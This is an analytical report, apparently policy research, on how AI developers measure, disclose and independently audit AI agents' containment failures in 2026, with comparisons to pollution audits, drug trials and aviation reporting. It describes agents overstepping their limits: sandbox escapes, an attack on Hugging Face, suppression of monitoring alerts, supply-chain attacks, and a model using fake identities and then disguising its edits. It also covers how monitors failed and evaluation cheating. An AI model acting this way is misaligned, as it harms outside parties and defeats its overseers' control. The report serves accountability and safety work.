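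The figure of 80 comes from the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which the state filed against OpenAI on November 16. The complaint says OpenAI admitted the number to the Attorney General's office. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by then, according to IBTimes UK, so it had published at most about a third of those it knew of. Not all 80 were successful attacks, and the court has not tested the state's claims. In NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI said that the state had singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it would keep sharing information.

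The state asked OpenAI directly, so its count depends on what the company detected rather than on what it chose to publish. California could test OpenAI's detection by checking how many of the incidents that outsiders found independently were already among the company's 80. If few were, that would show that OpenAI misses many of its agents' escapes. A high overlap would be weaker evidence of good detection, as it was when OpenAI compared its monitor with employee reports.

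The rate of losses of control can't be calculated from the 80 cases without the number of test runs. It would be one in 1,250 if there were 100,000 runs, and one in 1.25 million if there were 100 million. A developer could also halve its count by running half as many tests.

### How searching changes the count

Most of these cases became public after July, but some happened earlier. Anthropic's breaches date back to April. OpenAI found the June access to the Medicare portal during a review begun partly because of the Hugging Face attack. One company's disclosure led others to search, and they found older cases. Cross places the known escapes "between July and August 2026", which is roughly when the companies disclosed them.

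A chart of incidents by date of disclosure would therefore show a surge that owes a lot to the searching. A chart by date of event avoids this but has the opposite problem, because recent months are incomplete. Take an invented developer whose agents escape 12 times every month. A quarter of the escapes come to light in the same month, and another quarter in each of the next three. At the end of November its records look like this:

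| Month of escape | True number | Known by the end of November |
|---|---|---|
| August | 12 | 12 |
| September | 12 | 9 |
| October | 12 | 6 |
| November | 12 | 3 |

Reporting delays make the number of known escapes fall by 75%, though nothing has improved. Epidemiologists correct for the same effect by using the delays in earlier months to scale up recent infection counts. Too few AI incidents have precise dates to make such a correction reliable. Readers can still discount any claim of improvement that rests on the latest quarter, particularly when delays of three months are normal.

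A search of old transcripts can also supply the total number of runs, which incident lists lack. Anthropic examined 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found six that led to a breach, or about one in 23,500. Four of the six attacked the same company in the same scenario, so it is safer to count those four as one incident. That leaves three incidents, or about one in 47,000 runs. With only three, the usual 95% interval runs from about one in 230,000 to one in 16,000.

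This figure is much better evidence than a count of three breaches with no denominator, and other developers could produce one too. But Anthropic does not report what share of breaches its search finds, so six is a minimum. If a test with planted breaches had shown that the search finds 80% of them, the estimate would rise to seven or eight. The July search also either missed the fourth breach, which Anthropic disclosed in September, or did not cover the runs in question, unless that breach took place after the search.

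The denominator of 141,006 runs may also be too broad. All three incidents involved environments from one outside supplier, Irregular, and required an internet connection that should not have been there. If, hypothetically, 1,000 of the runs had an open connection, the rate among those would be six in 1,000. Anyone deciding whether to give Claude internet access in a hacking test needs the rate for connected runs, which Anthropic could probably calculate from its network settings.

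Cross reports that agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of the UK AI Security Institute's 122 test runs (8.2%, with an interval of roughly 4% to 15%). That is about 1,900 times the rate in Anthropic's search. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the institute had deliberately switched internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off, and some of its prompts were misconfigured. Its agents therefore had far more opportunity to do harm, and the two organisations may also have counted different actions. Both rates can be right for the conditions in which they were measured, but they are not general rates for Claude or any other model.

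These searches are possible only if developers keep records. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and the companies that deploy agents retain activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools, and make them available to investigators on request. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth. If each log entry also recorded the type of run and how many such runs took place that month, the developer would not have to reconstruct the denominator of an incident rate later.

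### What developers must report by law

Nearly all the disclosures described so far were voluntary. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that developers often made them weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found the breakout. The largest developers must now report some incidents under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. A voluntary code of practice supplements the EU act.

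| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| What triggers a report | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Largely the same events as in California | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of fundamental rights |
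| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | Without undue delay; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Who receives it | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Purely internal models | Covered | Covered on similar terms | Doubtful if the developer never releases the model |

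Most of the incidents in the earlier table would probably not trigger a report in California. Nobody died or was injured, and the law reserves "catastrophic" for events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An agent that reads aggregate health statistics without permission falls far below that threshold. OpenAI's October finding that agents could suppress monitoring alerts comes closest to qualifying, because the law covers models that deceive their developer to get around its monitoring. But the deception must also show a materially greater catastrophic risk, and the developer judges first whether it does. The state brought its November suit under its general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

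The EU's code goes further in one respect, setting a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks by a model. If that deadline had applied in Australia, OpenAI would have missed it, because it notified the government at least ten days after discovering the incident. However, the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. EconoTimes describes the model in the Medicare case as a research model, and the model that led the attack on Hugging Face was also one. The exemption therefore covers some of the activity in which agents' most serious escapes have occurred. Ezell and colleagues note that a draft of the code called for root cause analysis of incidents without explaining how to conduct it or what information to use.

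Deadlines that start at discovery also don't limit the time before discovery, when the longest delays occur. Anthropic disclosed its breaches six days after finding them, well within California's 15-day limit, but the oldest had gone unnoticed for about three months or more. If a developer never searches its old transcripts, it discovers nothing and the deadline never begins. The law would do more to shorten these delays if it required periodic searches of high-risk runs.

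The public will see little of what developers report to California, which exempts the reports from its public records law and will publish only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. The state's reporting form covers the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description and whether it arose from internal use of a model, but not the number of comparable runs.

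## Self-reporting and paid auditing in other industries

Companies in other industries also report on their own products and pay for their own audits. In several cases researchers have compared those reports with independent measurements, which outsiders can rarely do with AI developers' incident counts.

### Auditors chosen and paid by factories

The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). From 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat had to choose and pay an outside firm to audit them each year. The firm visited three times a year to measure pollutants in the plant's air emissions and waste water. As formal safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three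 years in a row, and firms that filed false reports could lose their certification. But plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions for two years. About half kept the old system, and the researchers made four changes for the rest:

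- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of each auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges' readings.

The colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors, so the researchers could check the auditors' reports in both groups against a second set of measurements.

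Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in air, while the colleges found that 59% did, so the auditors reported at most about one in eight violations. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within its limit. Auditors reported 73% of particulate readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found only 19% in that range. Some plants were much cleaner than their audits showed, perhaps because inventing a reading just under the limit cost less than documenting a very low one.

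The four changes cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where 39% of auditors' particulate readings fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

Plants with more truthful audits also reduced their emissions, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits did not rise significantly. The estimate depends on a few very high readings, which the researchers consider genuine, and falls to 0.11 when they cap the top 1% of readings.

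The researchers tested the changes as a package, so they can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the other parts would be weak on their own. If plants could still choose their auditors, those known for leniency would win business. Without re-measurement, an auditor could keep a higher fee and invent the readings as before.

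Gujarat's regulator approved a version of the reforms in 2012 and put it into force in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which supported the study. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes software that now assigns auditors at random across the state, so neither plants nor officials can choose them.

India adopted national audit rules in 2025, but they may not go as far as the Gujarat study, in which the researchers changed both who chose the auditors and who paid them. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that the rules provide for random assignment of auditors. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that plants can still hire auditors to check their own compliance, and that the rules leave payment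 to later government guidelines.

### Drug trials paid for by manufacturers

Drug manufacturers pay for many of the trials that test their products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) compared these with trials that had other sponsors. The review, written for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, included 75 studies of more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

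Manufacturers' trials produced more favourable results and conclusions than other trials. Their conclusions were also about 17% less likely to match their results (95% interval 2% to 30%, from six papers). Standard checks for bias, such as checking how a trial assigns patients to treatments, did not explain the difference.

Unlike the Gujarat trial, the review has no independent measurement to check the results against. Trials with other sponsors can also be wrong, and manufacturers might choose to test drugs that are more likely to work. Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* notes that the reviewers couldn't combine 19 papers on the size of drugs' effects because the papers reported their data differently.

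*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials of the same pairs of psychiatric drugs under different sponsors, which made the choice of drugs less likely to explain differences in results. A drug appeared substantially more effective when its manufacturer paid for the trial. ScienceBlog gives the example of the antidepressant Effexor, which did better than Prozac in 12 of 14 trials funded solely by its maker but in only one of three others. A split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time even if sponsorship made no difference. Oostrom's wider analysis, which began with 509 trials, is therefore much better evidence than this example.

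Oostrom found that selective publication was an important part of the explanation. Suppose a company runs 20 honest trials of its drug against an equally good rival, and its drug comes out ahead in ten by chance. If the company publishes those ten and three of the others, 77% of the published trials favour its drug. A reviewer who checked all 13 would find nothing wrong, because the bias lies in the choice of which trials to publish. Pre-registration, in which researchers publicly record a trial before they have its results, lets others see which trials are missing. Oostrom found that it may overcome the bias.

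Sponsored trials still mostly favour their sponsors. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* includes 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of the trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. These figures may overstate the rate among all sponsored trials, because the sample includes only the most cited trials of those years and successful trials may attract more citations.

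Published trial reports can also leave out harms. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites one assessment of six leading medical journals, which found that 27% of trial articles gave no information on severe adverse events.

### Drug reactions that doctors did not report

Once a drug is on sale, regulators rely partly on doctors and other health workers to report suspected side effects. *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms* summarises a 2006 review of under-reporting by Hazell and Shakir. The review covered 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the reactions reported with those researchers had detected by other means, such as monitoring in hospitals. The median estimate was that 94% of reactions went unreported. For specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85%.

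Large undercounts can arise without the conflict of interest found in Gujarat. Doctors seldom profit from hiding a drug's side effects, but they may fail to connect an illness with the drug, or may recognise the reaction and never report it. Hailu and Mohammed (2020) found in *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Ethiopia* that about a third of health workers did not know how to report a reaction.

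Even severe drug reactions can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a study of 674 Canadian cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which only 4% of cases were reported to the national programme. Doctors almost certainly noticed the illness itself. But an Australian centre filed reports for about 72% of its patients with severe skin reactions, so low reporting isn't inevitable.

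Under-reporting varies so much that it is hard to estimate the true number of drug reactions from the number reported. The middle half of Hazell and Shakir's estimates ran from 82% to 98% unreported. If a regulator received 60 reports, the true number of reactions would be about 330 at the lower rate and 3,000 at the higher. Trends in reports are also hard to interpret. Reports of serious reactions to the US drug regulator rose 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, much faster than prescriptions, and either more harm or better reporting could have contributed.

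*Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) shows how a company can measure its own undercount of drug reactions. The researchers, who work for the drug company Laboratorios Sophia, compared reactions per 10,000 daily doses in its ordinary reports with the same rate in a study that actively looked for reactions. An AI developer could do the same by reading every transcript from a sample of high-risk runs and comparing the failure rate with the rate in its ordinary incident log.

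### Cars that passed in the laboratory

Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently in emissions tests than on the road. In a laboratory test, a car runs on rollers through a standard routine, which its software can recognise. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) instead measured emissions on the road. According to the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), which commissioned the work, three diesel cars carried portable instruments over set routes in California, and one of them also covered nearly 4,000 kilometres. Two of the three were also tested in a laboratory for comparison.

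On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). Testing three cars was enough to show that cars approved for sale could exceed the limit many times over, though three is too few to estimate a fleet's average emissions.

The road tests showed that the laboratory results understated emissions from these cars, but did not by themselves prove deception. ICCT notes that diesel vehicles generally emit more nitrogen oxides on the road than in certification tests, partly because of poor maintenance, equipment failure and badly designed tests. Investigators needed evidence about the software to establish that Volkswagen had installed a "defeat device" to hide its cars' emissions from regulators.

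### Candid reports from pilots

Aviation offers evidence that people will report their own mistakes under the right conditions. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can send confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which enforces the rules, pays for the system, but NASA runs it. According to AVweb's *NASA Forms*, if someone breaks a rule by accident, commits no crime and reports the problem within ten days, the FAA may still record a violation but won't impose a fine or suspend the person's certificate.

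These terms give a pilot a selfish reason to be candid. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* argues that people will generally share what they know if the system protects their identity and shields them from punishment, and that their reports can explain why something went wrong. NASA is defending its own programme, but fear of blame plausibly keeps people silent, and ASRS removes much of that fear.

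Even candid reports don't show how often incidents happen. The article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns that the system's reports are not a statistically valid dataset, although people often treat them as one. Nobody knows what share of incidents pilots report, and the offer of immunity probably encourages reports of accidental rule-breaking more than of other hazards.

NASA also surveyed pilots to estimate rates, but a National Academies review concluded that nobody should use the results to measure rates or trends (Wood, 2009, *Safety survey yields unreliable data*). The review found that 240 pilots reported 928 landings on a runway that another aircraft was occupying or crossing. About 20 of those pilots accounted for 54% of the landings, and one claimed 100. Many respondents also seem to have rounded their answers, as people do when they can't remember exact numbers, so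 even honest answers may not give a reliable rate.

### Where AI developers are similar and different

Each cause of misleading reports in these industries has a counterpart at an AI developer.

| Cause | Counterpart at an AI developer | Remedy from the other industry |
|---|---|---|
| The audited company chooses and pays its auditor | The developer chooses outside testers and sets their terms | Random assignment, central payment and re-measurement |
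| The company publishes selectively | The developer decides which incidents and test results to release | Public registration before results are known |
| Staff fail to notice or report harm | A monitor misses an escape, or a reviewer dismisses the alert | Active searches to measure the undercount |
| Staff fear blame | An engineer hesitates to report a badly configured sandbox | Confidential reports to a separate body, with limited immunity |
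| The product behaves differently under test | A model recognises an evaluation | Measurement in ordinary use |

The comparison with other industries is strongest for selective publication and unreported harm. OpenAI had publicly reported at most about a third of the incidents it acknowledged to California, and Anthropic took about three months to notice its earliest breaches. Fear of blame may also contribute, but little public evidence shows how often it keeps AI developers' staff silent. Any OpenAI employee can flag a case, but the flag goes to the company's own staff, whereas a pilot's report goes to an agency that can't punish the pilot.

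The Volkswagen comparison is weaker as an explanation of why an AI model might behave differently when tested. Volkswagen deliberately installed software that recognised emissions tests, while a model can learn to recognise tests as a side effect of training. But in both cases, measurements in ordinary use can expose the difference in behaviour.

A bigger difference is that AI has no agreed way to measure containment. Gujarat's particulate limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and the auditors and colleges used the same technology and procedures, so the researchers could score auditors' accuracy and pay them for it. But two honest reviewers of an AI agent's transcript may disagree about whether the agent exceeded its task. If two teams agreed on only 70 of 100 transcripts, a bonus for matching the second team would partly reward auditors for guessing that team's opinions. Developers and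 auditors could begin with narrower events that they can check in a log, such as a connection from a sandbox to an unapproved address.

Containment failures are also much rarer than pollution violations. Under Gujarat's old system, about 44% of the colleges' readings exceeded a limit, so the colleges could expose false reports with a modest sample. Anthropic's search found about one breach in 23,500 runs, so anyone checking an AI auditor's work would have to re-examine high-risk runs or plant failures instead of drawing a random sample.

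The researchers who tested Volkswagen's cars needed only the cars, instruments and a public road. Outsiders can test a public model in a similar way, but they can't observe an agent inside a developer's network without the developer's help. Internal models led some of the worst escapes of 2026, so outsiders need developers' help in the cases where their measurements would be most useful.

AI testing has some advantages over the other fields. Developers can keep complete transcripts, which are more reliable than a pilot's memory. They can also give two teams identical copies of a model, whereas a factory's emissions may change in the ten days between an audit and a second visit. Randomly assigning auditors would stop a developer from choosing a lenient one even if only five companies took part, but that would be too few to measure the effect in a trial like Gujarat's.

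Better information also reduced pollution mainly where the regulator was likely to act on it. Gujarat's regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The plants with the highest readings were the ones that cleaned up. AI developers face weaker pressure, since most known 2026 incidents probably fell below California's threshold for mandatory reporting.

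## Independent testing and investigation of AI developers

In Gujarat, auditors reported pollution more truthfully once plants no longer chose or paid them. An outside tester of an AI developer can belong to a separate organisation and still depend on the developer for its invitation, its data and its permission to publish. How independent a test is depends on:

- who chooses the tester;
- who pays for the work;
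- what the tester can see and run;
- who decides which questions the tester examines;
- who can redact the findings or stop their publication.

In every recent case the developer chose the tester or at least accepted it. Even AISI, a government body, tests models from Anthropic and OpenAI through what it has described as voluntary collaborations. Funding seems to be less of a problem than it was in Gujarat. The British government funds AISI, and METR is a nonprofit that raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. The table compares six cases on the remaining points. A dash marks a term that the cited accounts do not give.

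| Case (2026) | Access | Scope | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's assessment of four companies, February–March | Internal models with their raw reasoning, and other non-public information | Risks from agents working inside the companies | Companies could redact their own information but not block the report |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July–August | About 1,300 transcripts, over six days | OpenAI set the dates and excluded its safeguards and its response | OpenAI could redact non-public information |
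| AISI's agent tests, July and September | Models with cyber classifiers off | AISI designed the tests | AISI published its own findings |
| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment assessment, October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | One section of that report | Anthropic could redact or veto |
| METR's study of the pace of research at Anthropic, November | Internal data and staff interviews | How much AI speeds up the company's research | Anthropic could redact, and METR could say so |
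| METR's inquiry into four breaches by Claude models, announced in September | Transcripts, including some from outside the period of the breaches, and staff | The four breaches | – |

Anthropic's veto over the October review was the strongest power any developer is known to have held in these cases. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that the company redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change during the publication process. That is good evidence about this review, but a veto also affects which reviews are published. If a company invited ten reviews and vetoed the two harshest, the reviewers who wrote the other eight could all truthfully state that nothing had been redacted.

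METR spent 11 weeks studying how far AI speeds up Anthropic's own research and found that benchmark scores for the company's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this and lists which important evidence METR could and could not discuss, so readers know where the argument has gaps. They still have to trust METR's judgement, and METR acknowledges that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations.

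Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This is a reasonable defence of secrecy about research methods, but it would be a poor reason to hide how often agents escape, because a failure rate gives competitors no method to copy.

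### METR's assessment of four companies

METR conducted the broadest outside assessment so far, which concerned "rogue deployments", defined by METR as sets of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Between February 16 and March 16, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. The companies also described how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each on what non-public information it could disclose, and then wrote the public report.

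METR organised the evidence under means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards). It concluded that agents plausibly had all three for starting a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially in the following months.

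The public report did not need the companies' approval, which METR calls a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But any company could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the release of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company did. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

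METR also writes that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement calls, such as which redactions it contested. It tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment. Leaving out weak claims is ordinary editing, and METR stands by its conclusions. The lack of comparisons is a bigger loss, because the report gives little help to a customer who wants to know which of the four companies contains its agents best. A company that contains its agents badly therefore risks less by taking part.

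Within two months of the end of the assessment, OpenAI's agents were leaving one another messages on the package server, and in July about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face. For days they worked together on something that no human had approved, though this was not quite a rogue deployment because OpenAI had started the agents itself. The attack fits METR's view that such a deployment would not be very robust, because Hugging Face cut the agents off and OpenAI later stopped the runs. But agents had got back onto the internet soon after OpenAI repaired the server, so they were more resilient than the word "small" might suggest.

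METR identified the right kind of danger, but its conclusion that agents "plausibly" could start something small would also have been compatible with a summer without incidents. METR tentatively plans a similar exercise for late 2026, and a forecast of the number and size of such incidents would be easier to check afterwards.

The assessment also relied on what Anthropic knew, a weakness that better contract terms would not have removed. In January 2026, before the assessment began, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during an Anthropic evaluation. Anthropic did not find out until August, so it could not have told METR. Assessors who rely on a company's knowledge will miss incidents it has not detected, even if its staff are honest.

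### The inquiry into Claude's breaches

Anthropic discovered the January breach because it was preparing for an outside inquiry. Its July search of about 141,000 evaluation runs had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, and staff found them while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and logs from sub-agents. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

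Finding all four known incidents is compatible with a recall as low as 47% at the usual 5% significance level. Recall for unknown incidents could be lower still, because Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. The larger search's rate of four incidents in 481 million transcripts, or about one in 120 million, isn't a useful failure rate either, because most of those transcripts probably come from agents that had no route to the internet.

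Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it described the first three breaches as closer to operational failures, because Claude regularly called the internet a simulation in its reasoning. After a longer analysis, it concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified what they were doing, and had pursued their task recklessly. In one experiment, researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run from chosen points and edited the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real did not meaningfully change its behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

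Anthropic also gave Congress the earlier explanation, according to criticisms from Nathan Calvin that thezvi relays in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. In a letter, the company said the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration. It later walked this back. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself publicly, but for some weeks the public had only the more reassuring account, written by the company whose models were involved.

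Anthropic's tests of its own monitors show another reason for outside investigators. The company's new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour. But its new offline monitors, which read the chain of thought, would have missed the Mythos 5 breach, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated, as the model had. A human investigator can check such a claim against the records of the systems the agent reached.

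METR's agreement with Anthropic initially runs for eight weeks, compared with six days at OpenAI. METR may examine transcripts from outside the period of the breaches, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. These terms should make it much easier to find out whether the incidents are part of a wider pattern, a question OpenAI's terms excluded. Both sides must agree to any extension, so Anthropic has a say in when the inquiry ends, although it says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. The Indian Express points out that METR's November study is separate from this inquiry.

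### AISI's tests on live and simulated networks

AISI designs its own tests, and one of them went wrong in July 2026. In the 122 runs mentioned earlier, AISI tasked seven models with attacking two simulated company networks. The developers' cyber classifiers were off, and the agents had internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in ten of the runs.

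In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure the maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the request, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no real-world harm as a result.

The pooled rate of 8.2% hides a large difference between models.

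| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models combined | 44 | 0 | 0% (upper bound 6.6%) |

The runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity by a single agent. With independent runs, chance alone would produce a gap as wide as the one between Mythos 5 and Sol only about 2% of the time, but that figure doesn't apply here. The table is therefore good evidence that Mythos 5 can behave this way, but much weaker evidence that it does so in a fifth of such runs.

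AISI lists several conditions that made the behaviour more likely. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt made the task appear unsolvable within the intended scope. Nobody had told the agents not to use the open internet against outsiders. OpenAI adds that the prompt named several systems as out of scope but did not explain how agents could and could not use their internet access. The faulty prompts are only part of the explanation, because some agents went beyond their limits even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended.

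AISI is independent of the developers, but it was running these agents itself, so its account of the incident is also a self-report. It shares some features with OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack. On July 21, four days before the activity began, AISI had reported that every model it tested attempted to cheat in some of its cyber evaluations. Sol did so in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI still had no monitoring designed to watch these runs live, and it acknowledges that it was too slow to reconsider its internet access policy. Its security team noticed the problem on July 28 because an agent had sent data through Tor, an anonymity network. An agent using an ordinary connection might have continued for longer.

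AISI ended every run within an hour of being alerted. It began auditing past evaluations, and had scanned around 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It also intends to have METR review the incident, though the two had not agreed on the scope when AISI published its report.

AISI then tested for this kind of attack inside a simulation, where no agent could harm anyone. In 29.2% of runs with its cyber classifiers off, GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people use. Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best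 judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

OpenAI's tests rank the two newer models in the opposite order. In the test from its launch announcement, Astra never went beyond its authorised target, while Sol did so 48% of the time. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that the announcement left out the independent findings, although the system card includes some.

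Both results can be right. OpenAI's scenario clearly prohibited attacking the target, while AISI's was more ambiguous, and in the tests described earlier Astra attacked outside targets far less often when the instructions ruled them out. Astra may be better than Sol at respecting explicit boundaries but more likely to overstep vague ones. However, it still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. The rate of completed attacks also depends on a model's skill as well as its readiness to try. A customer who had read only OpenAI's announcement would have expected Astra to be safer in every respect.

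These rates can't be used as failure rates for ordinary customers, because few of them ask an agent to break into a network, and OpenAI's standard safeguards, which AISI turned off, are meant to block such attacks. If one task in 100,000 put Astra in a comparable situation and the safeguards missed a tenth of its attacks, a rate of 29.2% would mean about 0.3 completed attacks per million tasks. Both inputs are invented, and only the developers could measure the real values. The rates are much more relevant to hacking evaluations at AI companies, where agents routinely attack networks with their classifiers off.

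AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its Astra result. As in other tests, it could bias the result in either direction. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 breach, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, and only after stating that their environment was simulated. The July incident does show that such attacks also happen outside simulations.

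### AI Assurance Levels

Testers describe their access in different ways, which makes their conclusions hard to compare. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit can support.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company, with conclusions mainly about a particular system | The peak of current practice, and the recommended baseline |
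| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements, covering risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, with evidence on the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Evidence strong enough to rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

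The evidence could include a model's internal workings, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power and makes decisions, and interviews with staff. At the higher levels, auditors would need to verify more of it themselves. For instance, an auditor who receives a table of monitoring alerts is relying on the developer's software and staff. If the auditor searches the raw transcripts separately, the developer's errors don't directly affect the audit's results.

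By these descriptions, METR's October review was probably no higher than AAL-1, because it relied only on Anthropic's own report. The four-company assessment came closer to AAL-2, since METR tested internal models and looked at whole companies, but much of its information still came from the participants. Nobody has done an audit that could rule out deception.

Defining the highest level by deception may mislead readers about what goes wrong at lower levels. Anthropic's staff did not know about the January breach, so they were not hiding it from METR. OpenAI's leaders did not understand what their responders had found in June. An auditor's own search for containment failures may be worthwhile well before anyone suspects a developer of lying.

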